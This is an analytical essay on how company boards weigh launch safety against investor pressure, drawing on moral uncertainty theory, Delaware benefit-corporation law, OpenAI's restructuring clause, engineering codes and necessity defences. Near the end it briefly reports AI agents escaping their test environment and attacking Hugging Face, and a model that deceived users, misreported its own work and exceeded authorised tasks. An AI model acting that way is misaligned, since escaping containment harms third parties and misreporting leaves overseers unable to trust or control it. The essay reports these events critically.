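How people divide up options also matters for Tarsney's own method. He answers Jackson and Smith's puzzle about the two skiers by judging each shot separately instead of scoring the pair as one option. Awkwardly, this means you may shoot both with a single bullet only if you could also have shot them one at a time. Likewise, a firm might be allowed to launch two products together only if it could have launched them separately.

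### Bargaining

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable one thinks it is. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it using a voting rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small party.

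If the delegates in the launch case all voted for their favourite option, there would be a 40% chance of delay, a 35% chance of limited release and a 25% chance of immediate launch. With this lottery, the chance of the accident is about 1 in 3,100, and the expected cost is $594 million under weighted balancing and $302 million under plain balancing. Limited release lowers all three figures, so every delegate has a reason to accept it. Delay would be worse than the lottery under plain balancing, and immediate launch would be worse under the other two rules.

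*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) formalises this reasoning by applying John Nash's theory of bargaining to moral doubt. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the parties have unequal power, each gain is first raised to an exponent that reflects the party's share of that power, which here would be the credence in that theory. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the solution unchanged, so the theories need no common scale. In the launch case, with the lottery as the alternative to a deal, the solution is limited release.

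Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but they tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness. In a later version of their paper, they compared bargaining with a normalised form of expected choiceworthiness and left open which is better.

A related proposal in *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it. A firm could apply this to a safety budget more easily than to a launch date, which is harder to divide.

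Bargaining can also fail. Suppose the lexical rule ranks all forbidden options equally. Its delegates would then consider limited release no better than launching now and would rather keep their 40% chance of delay, so no deal would improve on the lottery for all three rules.

| Method | Lexical rule ranks forbidden risks | Lexical rule treats them alike |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable theory | Delay | Delay |
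| Expected choiceworthiness, infinite scale | Delay | Delay |
| Normalised scores | Limited release | Delay |
| Pairwise votes | Limited release | Limited release |
| Borda rule | Limited release | Tie between limited release and delay |
| Bargaining | Limited release | No deal |

None of these methods selects immediate launch outright, though the lottery could still select it if bargaining failed. The board may also be unsure which method to use and how to resolve that doubt. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this regress ends in practice because people cannot have doubts at infinitely many levels.

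### Directors who choose their own credences

Directors who want to launch can give plain balancing more credence than it deserves. This manipulation is easier under My Favourite Theory than under pairwise voting. My Favourite Theory leads to immediate launch as long as plain balancing is the most probable theory, and 25% was enough for that once the board had split the rival theories. Under pairwise voting, plain balancing would need more than half of the credence.

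The board could reduce suspicion by publishing the range of credences that support its choice. Limited release wins both pairwise votes as long as the lexical rule and plain balancing each have less than half of the credence, assuming the lexical rule ranks smaller forbidden risks above larger ones. An outsider who rejects the board's exact figures might still accept that range. As with a cut-off, the board could also let someone disinterested set the credences in advance.

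Even honest credences are only the board's own. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* distinguishes a person's own moral uncertainty from the fact that other people will reach different conclusions. The 10 million outsiders may be much more confident in the lexical rule than the directors are, but none of these methods gives their credences any weight. A board that chose limited release would be putting the outsiders at risk to hedge against its own moral mistakes. It would need a further argument to justify that to people who are confident the release is wrong.

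### Choices that cannot be undone

A firm that delays a launch can still go ahead later, but deaths in an accident are irreversible. This seems to favour delay when the board is unsure which rule is right, since it might learn more in the meantime.

Learning which rule is right would not by itself justify much delay in the launch case. Suppose the board considers only the two balancing rules and a dollar matters equally under both. If the board knew which rule was right, it would launch now under plain balancing and choose limited release under weighted balancing, and the expected cost would fall from $325 million to $275 million. Certainty would therefore be worth $50 million, but a one-month wait would cost about $83 million if the investors' losses build up evenly. Even six months of thought would be unlikely to produce certainty.

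Other methods have trouble counting the value of learning. My Favourite Theory counts it only if the favourite theory does. In the full version of *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant lists as an open question whether internal bargaining can account for the value of moral information.

Limited release also lets the firm learn, and withdraw the product if a danger appears before an accident happens. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to reject immediate launch, which most of the methods already reject, than to prefer delay to limited release. The investors' losses may be permanent too, but money can make up for them.

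The answer changes if the accident could kill everyone. With 8.2 billion lives valued at $10 million each, even under plain balancing the expected cost is about $82 trillion for launching now, $16 trillion for limited release and $0.8 trillion for delay. Unless waiting also caused deaths on a huge scale, delay would be the right choice under all three rules, and the board would not need to know which rule was right. A mistake about the rules also could not be corrected after such an accident, because nobody would survive it.

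## Priority rules written into charters and professional codes

A company's charter may already contain a priority rule, so its board may not have to choose one, and the engineers who estimate the danger may have another in their professional code. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) begins with the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity. The promises sound alike, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors have to treat investors' money differently.

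### Balancing under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under § 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of these companies must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit, as Anthropic described to its investors. The section sets no weights, whereas British safety law requires a bias towards safety. In the launch case, a board that gave safety no extra weight would launch now and a board that used a multiplier of 10 would wait, but both would have done the balancing that § 365 requires.

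A court would probably not overturn either decision. Directors meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict of interest for a director. Without a conflict, a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because a Delaware company can protect its directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

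The 10 million outsiders could not sue over the balance, because under § 365 directors owe them no duty to strike it properly. They would have to rely on other law, such as negligence after an accident. Only stockholders can enforce the balance, and § 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's public offering therefore made such a suit much easier to bring, since 2% of the company would be worth $40 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. But a stockholder who qualifies may be more interested in challenging a costly delay than in protecting the outsiders.

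When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it wrote that the company's legal form gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh effects on outsiders alongside stockholders' interests, for example when deciding whether to deploy an AI system. In its share filing, Anthropic describes this balancing as a requirement. Both descriptions are fair, because Section 365 imposes a duty but courts review it so leniently that it works much like a permission.

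Anthropic accepted that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public, so it created the Trust. The trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. They must use this power to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the interests listed in § 365. The Trust therefore adds people to enforce the balance but does not give public safety more weight.

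The trustees' independence is also limited, because large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the share filing, a company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic had warned ordinary investors that they might lose such conflicts, and they have little say whether or not the Trust is overruled.

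### Removing a reason from the decision

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a set of commitments in return for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

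Such a rule can be described as what Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Colin would like to give up his job and write a book, which he could not do if he had to pay school fees. The promise gives him a reason to leave the book out of this decision, however much it matters to him.

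A rule that leaves a reason out is different from one that ranks it second. Suppose the firm in the launch case had a mission to save lives and a clause like OpenAI's. The table compares that clause with § 365 and with a lexical rule that ranks the danger from the product first and money second.

| Proposed decision | § 365 balancing | Danger first, money second | Mission only |
|---|---|---|---|
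| Launch now to save investors $500 million | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Launch now to save 500 patients | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Choose the cheaper of two equally safe designs, for the investors' sake | Permitted | Required | Forbidden |

The lexical rule lets directors use money to break ties, but the mission-only clause does not. Under that clause, the directors could still choose the cheaper design because waste would hurt the mission.

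The clause is also less protective than the lexical rule when launching would serve the mission. Launching early to save 500 patients would add 9.9 expected deaths, and directors who considered only the mission could accept that. OpenAI's clause puts the mission above investors, but not public safety above the mission. Read literally, "any other interest" excludes even the interests of people in danger, unless those interests are part of the mission, whereas § 365 would have required directors to consider them. A danger to 10 million people plainly bears on whether AI benefits humanity, but directors who sincerely believed that a dangerous release would do humanity more good than harm could approve it without breaking the clause.

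The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) narrows this gap by calling the mission a "public safety mission" that includes developing and distributing the technology safely. On that reading, a reckless release could hardly serve the mission. It is still unclear what directors should do when a release would be somewhat dangerous and very beneficial, because this reading makes safety and benefit both parts of the mission and the clause does not rank them.

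OpenAI has dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). This probably has little effect on the clause, because the California agreement relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

### How money can return through the mission

OpenAI's directors could argue that they may still consider revenue because it pays for research that serves humanity. This argument is easier to make because the nonprofit that controls the company, the OpenAI Foundation, is also a stockholder, with a 26% stake after the restructuring, according to Fortune (2026). If a delay cost stockholders a total of $500 million, the Foundation's share would be $130 million, which it might have spent on curing diseases. The clause excludes that loss as a stockholder's financial interest, but it also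 looks like a loss to the mission. The agreement does not settle which description applies.

The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, warns that this incentive could bias safety decisions towards speed.

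The clause applies only to safety and security. In other decisions, such as lobbying, the directors go back to balancing. OpenAI's earlier operating agreement ranked the mission above profit in every decision, so the new rule is stricter about investors' money but covers fewer decisions. OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could cost investors far more than any delay. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

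The public is better represented under OpenAI's settlement than under § 365. The nonprofit's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and Delaware's attorney general acts on their behalf. California's attorney general can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is barred from sitting on OpenAI Group's board.

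By October 2026, he was one of only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who did not sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site. The other was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher appointed in September who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. The other nine have to ignore stockholders' returns when they discuss safety and weigh those returns when they discuss almost anything else. Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

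### The engineers' code

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies to individual engineers rather than boards. Its first canon requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and its fourth requires them to serve each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees". The word "paramount" ranks the first duty above the second, so an engineer owes her employer loyalty only where it doesn't conflict with public safety.

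If someone overrules her judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the code also requires her to notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer who thought the early launch unsafe would have to tell the board and, if the launch went ahead anyway, probably a regulator. But the code does not specify how large a risk must be to count as endangering life, so she would still have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident was enough.

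NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on particular cases, has applied the ranking strictly. In Case 89-7, a client selling an occupied apartment building hired an engineer to inspect its structure and asked him to keep the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the client told him the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer warned the client that the occupants could be injured and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but told nobody else. The Board held that he should have informed the public authorities.

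An opinion like this has limited force. State licensing boards can discipline engineers under similar rules, but most states don't require a licence for many engineers who work for manufacturers. A firm can also treat a safety question as a management decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in cold weather. A senior manager told the company's vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, NASA launched, and the seven astronauts aboard died. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

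### Johnson & Johnson's Credo

Robert Wood Johnson wrote Johnson & Johnson's Credo in 1943. Under it, the company's "first responsibility" is to the patients, doctors, parents and others who use its products. Employees and communities come next, and stockholders are its "final responsibility". If the company follows the other principles, stockholders "should realize a fair return".

The last phrase makes it unclear whether the Credo is a priority rule. It could be read as saying that stockholders lose when interests conflict, or as a prediction that treating everyone else well will be profitable. If the order is a ranking, it does not always protect bystanders. If a product launch helped patients but endangered people living near the factory, the company's first responsibility, to patients, would outrank its third, to the community.

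The Credo's best-known test came in 1982, when somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million. In 2013, with the Credo still in place, the company agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion to settle American allegations that included promoting the antipsychotic drug Risperdal for unapproved uses. The Tylenol recall may also have saved a valuable brand, in which case managers could have ordered it without putting stockholders last.

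### Experiments on directors' choices

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from the effect of self-interest better than these histories can. In *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007), Jacob Rose gave experienced corporate directors hypothetical decisions in which a legal action would benefit shareholders but harm society. The directors recognised the ethical problem, but sometimes chose the legally defensible option over the one their own ethics favoured. They believed the law required them to maximise shareholder value within legal limits. Rose concluded that this belief drove their choices, so more ethics teaching would change little.

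Delaware law leaves directors much more freedom than the rule Rose's directors seem to have followed. If Rose was right about their motives, a charter that clearly required them to ignore shareholder value might change their decisions. Rose did not test such a charter, and his study predates Delaware's public benefit corporations by six years.

*Shareholders and Stakeholders* (2011), a later study by Renée Adams, Amir Licht and Lilach Sagiv, gives personality a larger role. It surveyed directors and chief executives of Swedish public companies, using dilemmas based on court cases. Those who cared more about power and achievement, and less about the welfare of people in general, sided more often with shareholders. The respondents all worked under the same national law, so a rule that lets directors balance the competing interests may produce quite different decisions depending on the directors'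 values.

Sven Fischer, Sebastian Goerg and Hanjo Hamann tested a norm more like § 365 in a laboratory experiment, *Cui Bono, Benefit Corporation?* (2015). Telling decision-makers to consider other people's interests did not overcome financial incentives to ignore them. Even without those incentives, the norm slightly reduced concern for others. Laboratory stakes are small and no one's safety depended on the choices, but the result gives some reason to doubt that telling directors to balance interests does much while their pay depends on the share price. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's clause, which tells directors to disregard one side's interests.

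### OpenAI's record under the clause

Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most direct evidence that the company's arrangement has some effect. He testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, that its questions had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the delays cost investors much or whether a balancing board would have ordered them anyway.

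According to the same review, OpenAI has not disclosed how it interprets "safety and security", although both the clause and the committee's right of approval depend on those words. Raz pointed out that exclusionary reasons differ in scope, and a narrow scope here could leave the exclusion with almost no effect. For example, how many staff should monitor an experimental model could count as a safety issue or as an ordinary budget matter, in which case the directors may consider stockholders' returns. The agreement covers everything the committee decides, but that does not help with problems the committee never hears about.

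The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, raised that concern. On 27 June, more than a week before the attack, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause.

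That rating is only a suspicion. Staff may underestimate a danger without considering investors at all, and the clause regulates what directors consider, not their employees' competence. But a committee of part-time directors can hardly apply the clause to a danger nobody reports to it, and the review found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". His account does not fit well with the Foundation's power to halt a release.

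On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further training.

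Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment. The clause allows this if she meant a trade-off between safety and usefulness to people, but not if she meant one between safety and revenue. The press accounts do not mention the clause or establish whether Kolter's committee took part. A company that cared only about profit might also have held back a product that misreported its own work, especially after a public scandal.

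OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models that September is somewhat better evidence, because the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But OpenAI has not published a figure for that disadvantage, and it paused only after its agents had got out of control again.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the clause, sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet tested the allegations. The suit claims public nuisance and unfair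 competition, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A court could uphold both claims without deciding what the directors were allowed to consider.

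## Financial pressure, necessity and duress as excuses

Suppose the firm in the launch case launches when it should have waited, then pleads that it had no choice. This could be a plea of necessity, that every alternative would have done more harm, or of duress, that nobody could fairly be expected to resist the pressure it was under. Necessity is usually a justification, so if the plea succeeds, the launch was not wrong. Duress is an excuse, which admits that the launch was wrong but reduces the blame.

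A board cannot use an excuse to decide what to do. Directors who ask whether they may launch early need a justification, and expecting to be forgiven is not one.

### The elements of each defence

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* is a draft criminal statute from 1962 that many states have used as a template. It covers necessity in § 3.02 and duress in § 2.09. Both sections apply only to criminal charges, such as recklessly putting others in danger of death, but they are also useful for testing the same pleas in moral arguments.

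Under § 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, an act is justifiable if the person believes it necessary to avoid a harm to herself or someone else, and that harm is greater than the one the law she breaks is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if legislators have provided for the situation separately or plainly meant to exclude it. A judge or jury, not the accused, decides which harm is greater (Carolina Academic Press, *§ 22.05 Model Penal Code*, 2022). Under § 2.09, a person has an excuse if someone coerced her by using or threatening unlawful force against her or another person, and a person of reasonable firmness in her situation would have been unable to resist.

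| Element | The firm's position |
|---|---|
| Necessity: the act was necessary | The firm could have delayed, renegotiated or entered insolvency proceedings |
| Necessity: the harm avoided was greater | Investors avoided losing $500 million, and the launch added 9.9 expected deaths |
| Duress: unlawful force against a person | Investors threatened to sue or withhold money, which is lawful and involves no force |
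| Duress: a person of reasonable firmness would have given in | Directors could have refused or resigned without danger to themselves |

Comparing the harms requires settling the disputed question of how much priority safety should get. At $10 million a life and with no extra weight on safety, the added deaths come to $99 million and launching was the lesser evil, but a multiplier of 10 raises that figure to $990 million and reverses the result. A firm that admits it should have waited has conceded that launching was not the lesser evil, so it cannot defend the launch as necessary.

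Even a firm that could not survive the delay has a lawful alternative. In the United States it can usually keep operating under a bankruptcy court's protection while it renegotiates its debts. If that fails, its investors and creditors lose money, a risk they took in the hope of a return. Nobody dies when a company is dissolved, though managers often talk about a company's survival as though it were a person's.

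Actual law is often stricter than the Code. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* reports that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that the states that did enact one restricted it heavily. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* requires the harm to be "imminent", and a loss that builds up over six months may not qualify. The version of duress in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong requires a threat of imminent death or serious injury.

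### Killing to stay alive

The classic case on necessity involved a far worse emergency than any company's. In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank, leaving three men and a cabin boy, Richard Parker, in an open boat. E-Law Resources' *R v Dudley and Stephens* reports that they had gone seven days without food and five without water when Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Parker, who was already close to death. The three men ate his body, and a ship rescued them four days later. The court rejected their plea of necessity and sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death for murder, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

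The jury accepted that there was no appreciable chance of saving anyone unless somebody died. But it also found, in a passage reproduced by Michigan State University, that even if someone had to be killed, killing the boy was no more necessary than killing any of the men. Dudley and Stephens chose Parker because he was weak and had no family. A firm in financial trouble makes a similar choice when it passes its difficulties on to outsiders. Somebody may have to bear a loss, but it is no more necessary for the neighbours to bear it than for the investors, and the only difference is that the neighbours have less chance to object.

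Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, admitted that judges must sometimes set standards they could not meet themselves. The Model Penal Code's drafters disagreed, and a criminal law textbook hosted on vLex quotes their view that the law is "hypocritical" if it imposes a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could meet. That is a good reason for recognising duress as an excuse. The outcome in 1884 came close to doing so, since the court condemned the killing and the Crown showed mercy to the killers. But a hungry sailor's plea depends on what starvation does to people, and missing a financial return does not affect board members that way.

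### Whether the firm made its own emergency

The firm in the launch case promised the launch date, so it helped to create the pressure it was under. The Code limits both necessity and duress when defendants contribute to their own predicament. Under § 3.02, a person who recklessly brought about the emergency can't use necessity as a defence to crimes that can be committed recklessly, and a person who negligently brought it about can't use it for crimes that can be committed negligently. Endangering people is typically a crime of recklessness, so a firm that recklessly put itself in this position would lose the necessity defence to that charge. The duress rule is stricter about recklessness, because according to vLex, someone who recklessly put herself where coercion was probable loses that defence for every crime.

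Taking the defence away from someone who caused the emergency can have odd results. Suppose a man carelessly starts a forest fire and can save a town only by burning his neighbour's field. He ought to burn it, and the law should not forbid this just because the fire was his fault. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, proposed letting such a person keep the defence for the later act while holding him liable for the earlier one, according to what he intended or foresaw when he created the emergency. Robinson conceded that such statutes would be complex and that prosecutors would find some of the facts hard to prove.

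According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), courts generally bar a defence when the accused created the conditions for it, while most theorists side with Robinson. Larry Alexander sees no theoretical puzzle here. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2021), he argues that we should assess a person's culpability separately each time she acts, so she can be culpable for the earlier act and blameless for the later one.

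Emil Decina knew he was prone to epileptic seizures but drove alone anyway. He had a seizure at the wheel, and his car killed four children. He could not control the car during the seizure, but in *People v. Decina* (1956) New York's highest court allowed the prosecution to go ahead because he had chosen to drive.

For the firm, the earlier act is signing the financing agreement. Suppose that when it signed, the firm saw a 1 in 5 chance that safety would require the delay, and knew that it would then give in to its investors. Signing without a clause allowing delay therefore added about 2 expected deaths, a fifth of the 9.9 that the early launch adds. Even if the pressure at the launch date completely excused the launch, it would not excuse signing. To excuse that, the firm would need to show that it was already under severe pressure when it signed, and that it had not caused this pressure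 either.

### The best case for an excuse

The plea of financial pressure is most sympathetic when nobody chose the pressure. For example, a banking crisis might cut off a careful firm's credit in the week its engineers discover the danger. If the firm waited, it would close, and 2,000 employees would lose their jobs in a town with no other large employer. Some might lose their homes or fall ill.

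These harms belong in a plea of necessity, because they are reasons to think that waiting would have been worse. If the firm weighs only the jobs against the added deaths, with no extra weight for safety, saving the jobs outweighs the danger once losing a job costs an employee more than $49,500. If safety counts ten times as much, the threshold is $495,000. Plain balancing would therefore often favour the launch. But the firm would also have to show that it had no safer way to protect its employees, such as a sale, a government loan or a fund for those it laid off.

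If the plea of necessity fails, a director's concern for employees may still partly excuse her. A director who endangered strangers because she could not bear to dismiss people she had worked with for 20 years deserves less blame than one who was protecting his bonus. But she still did wrong, and the firm owes those strangers what it would owe them after any other wrongful launch.

An individual with little power has a better excuse. Suppose a plant manager threatens to fire an inspector unless she approves a faulty batch, and her child's medical treatment depends on her health insurance. Under § 2.09 she has no defence, because dismissal is not unlawful force. Most people would still judge her leniently, especially if the manager would have found someone else to sign.

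The inspector's excuse does not pass to the firm. vLex's *§ 23.03 Distinguishing Duress from Necessity* points out that when duress excuses someone, whoever made the threat can usually be held accountable instead. The inspector can point to the plant manager, who can perhaps point to the board. The directors can point only to investors who wanted the return they were promised, and directors can usually resign without losing their homes. A company therefore cannot use its staff's excuses as its own, because the pressure that excuses them came from the company.

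### Whether financial pressure makes firms more dangerous

The plea also includes the factual claim that financial pressure leads firms to take less care. Good evidence supports this, though most of it concerns injuries to workers rather than disasters that kill people outside the firm.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating profit margins in the previous year, allowing for routes, experience and other conditions. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate was imprecise, but the link was stronger when she compared each airline with itself over time, so good management, which could raise both profits and safety, probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The effect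 seemed strongest for the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect for the larger ones, perhaps because regulators watched those more closely.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used American injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries in the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Because firms with heavy machinery may both borrow more and injure more people, Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three sudden changes in cash flow that affected some firms but not others: a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim that any one of these tests is conclusive, and an earlier, smaller study they cite found fewer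 safety violations at firms with more debt.

Pressure to meet profit forecasts matters as well as shortage of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that only just reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. The injury rate was about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat forecasts, according to Caskey and Ozel's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Cuts in discretionary spending and higher output per worker were both associated with more injuries at these firms, which suggests less training and supervision, faster work and longer hours.

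Peter Madsen found a similar pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their targets. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that less profitable airlines have more accidents, though both could be true if managers take the most risks when a target is just within reach.

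Lenders can also make workplaces more dangerous. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders often gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety for ordinary employees worsens after such breaches, and attributes the change to pressure to cut costs. Financial pressure may also harm people outside the firm. *Gone with the wind*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, finds that Chinese firms under pressure to meet profit forecasts between 2003 and 2012 emitted sulphur dioxide more intensively, especially where enforcement was weak.

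Other findings suggest that investors are not always to blame for unsafe work. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) links more analyst coverage to fewer injuries and suggests that analysts act as outside monitors. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how changes in world prices affected safety at American metal mines. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules, because stopping work for safety meant giving up more profit. When only a mine's cash flow improved, injuries fell. Mines can therefore become less safe when money is short or when there is more profit to be made, and a firm that neglects safety during a boom has little basis for using financial hardship as an excuse.

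### A predictable pressure calls for precaution

These studies help explain dangerous conduct, but they do not show that managers were unable to resist financial pressure. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker effect where unions were strong, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. If managers take more care when injuries are more expensive, they could have taken that care anyway, whereas Decina could not have stopped his seizure whatever the penalty.

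Published evidence that deadlines and debt tend to weaken safety work also makes it harder for a firm to say that the pressure took it by surprise. A firm that knows this can prepare before it is short of money. It can borrow less, keep a reserve that managers may spend only on delays, stop linking safety engineers' pay to launch dates, and give someone outside the chain of command the power to halt a launch. If it does none of this and later gives in, its earlier failure to prepare is worse because the pressure was predictable.

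Regulators, too, can use finances as a warning sign. Rose suggested that her results could help the Federal Aviation Administration decide where to send its inspectors. Inspectors should also visit during booms, judging by the evidence from the mines.

### A less careful rival

A firm may admit that it could have delayed a launch but argue that a less careful rival would then have gone ahead. If it means that launching made the public safer, it is offering a justification, which depends on whether the launch had that effect. If it means only that it would have lost customers, it is pleading financial pressure.

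A rival's recklessness does not by itself make the firm's own launch safer. Suppose the rival whose launch carries 20 expected deaths will go ahead whatever the firm does. By waiting six months, the firm still prevents 9.9 expected deaths, as many as if the rival did not exist. The rival matters only if the firm's launch would change what the rival does, or if both products create the same danger.

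The second possibility is common with information. Once one company has published instructions for making a poison, a second company that publishes them adds little danger. If a rival is 90% likely to release the same thing on the same day, and either release alone would create the full danger, an early release by the firm adds about 1 expected death rather than 9.9. The firm would still take part in the harm, like the assassin who shoots a man a second assassin would have shot anyway, but it could truthfully say that its restraint would probably have protected nobody.

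Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a real example of the argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version, from 2023, to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with commitments that depend largely on its competitors.

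The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives for dropping the company's commitment to pause unilaterally is that such a pause could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

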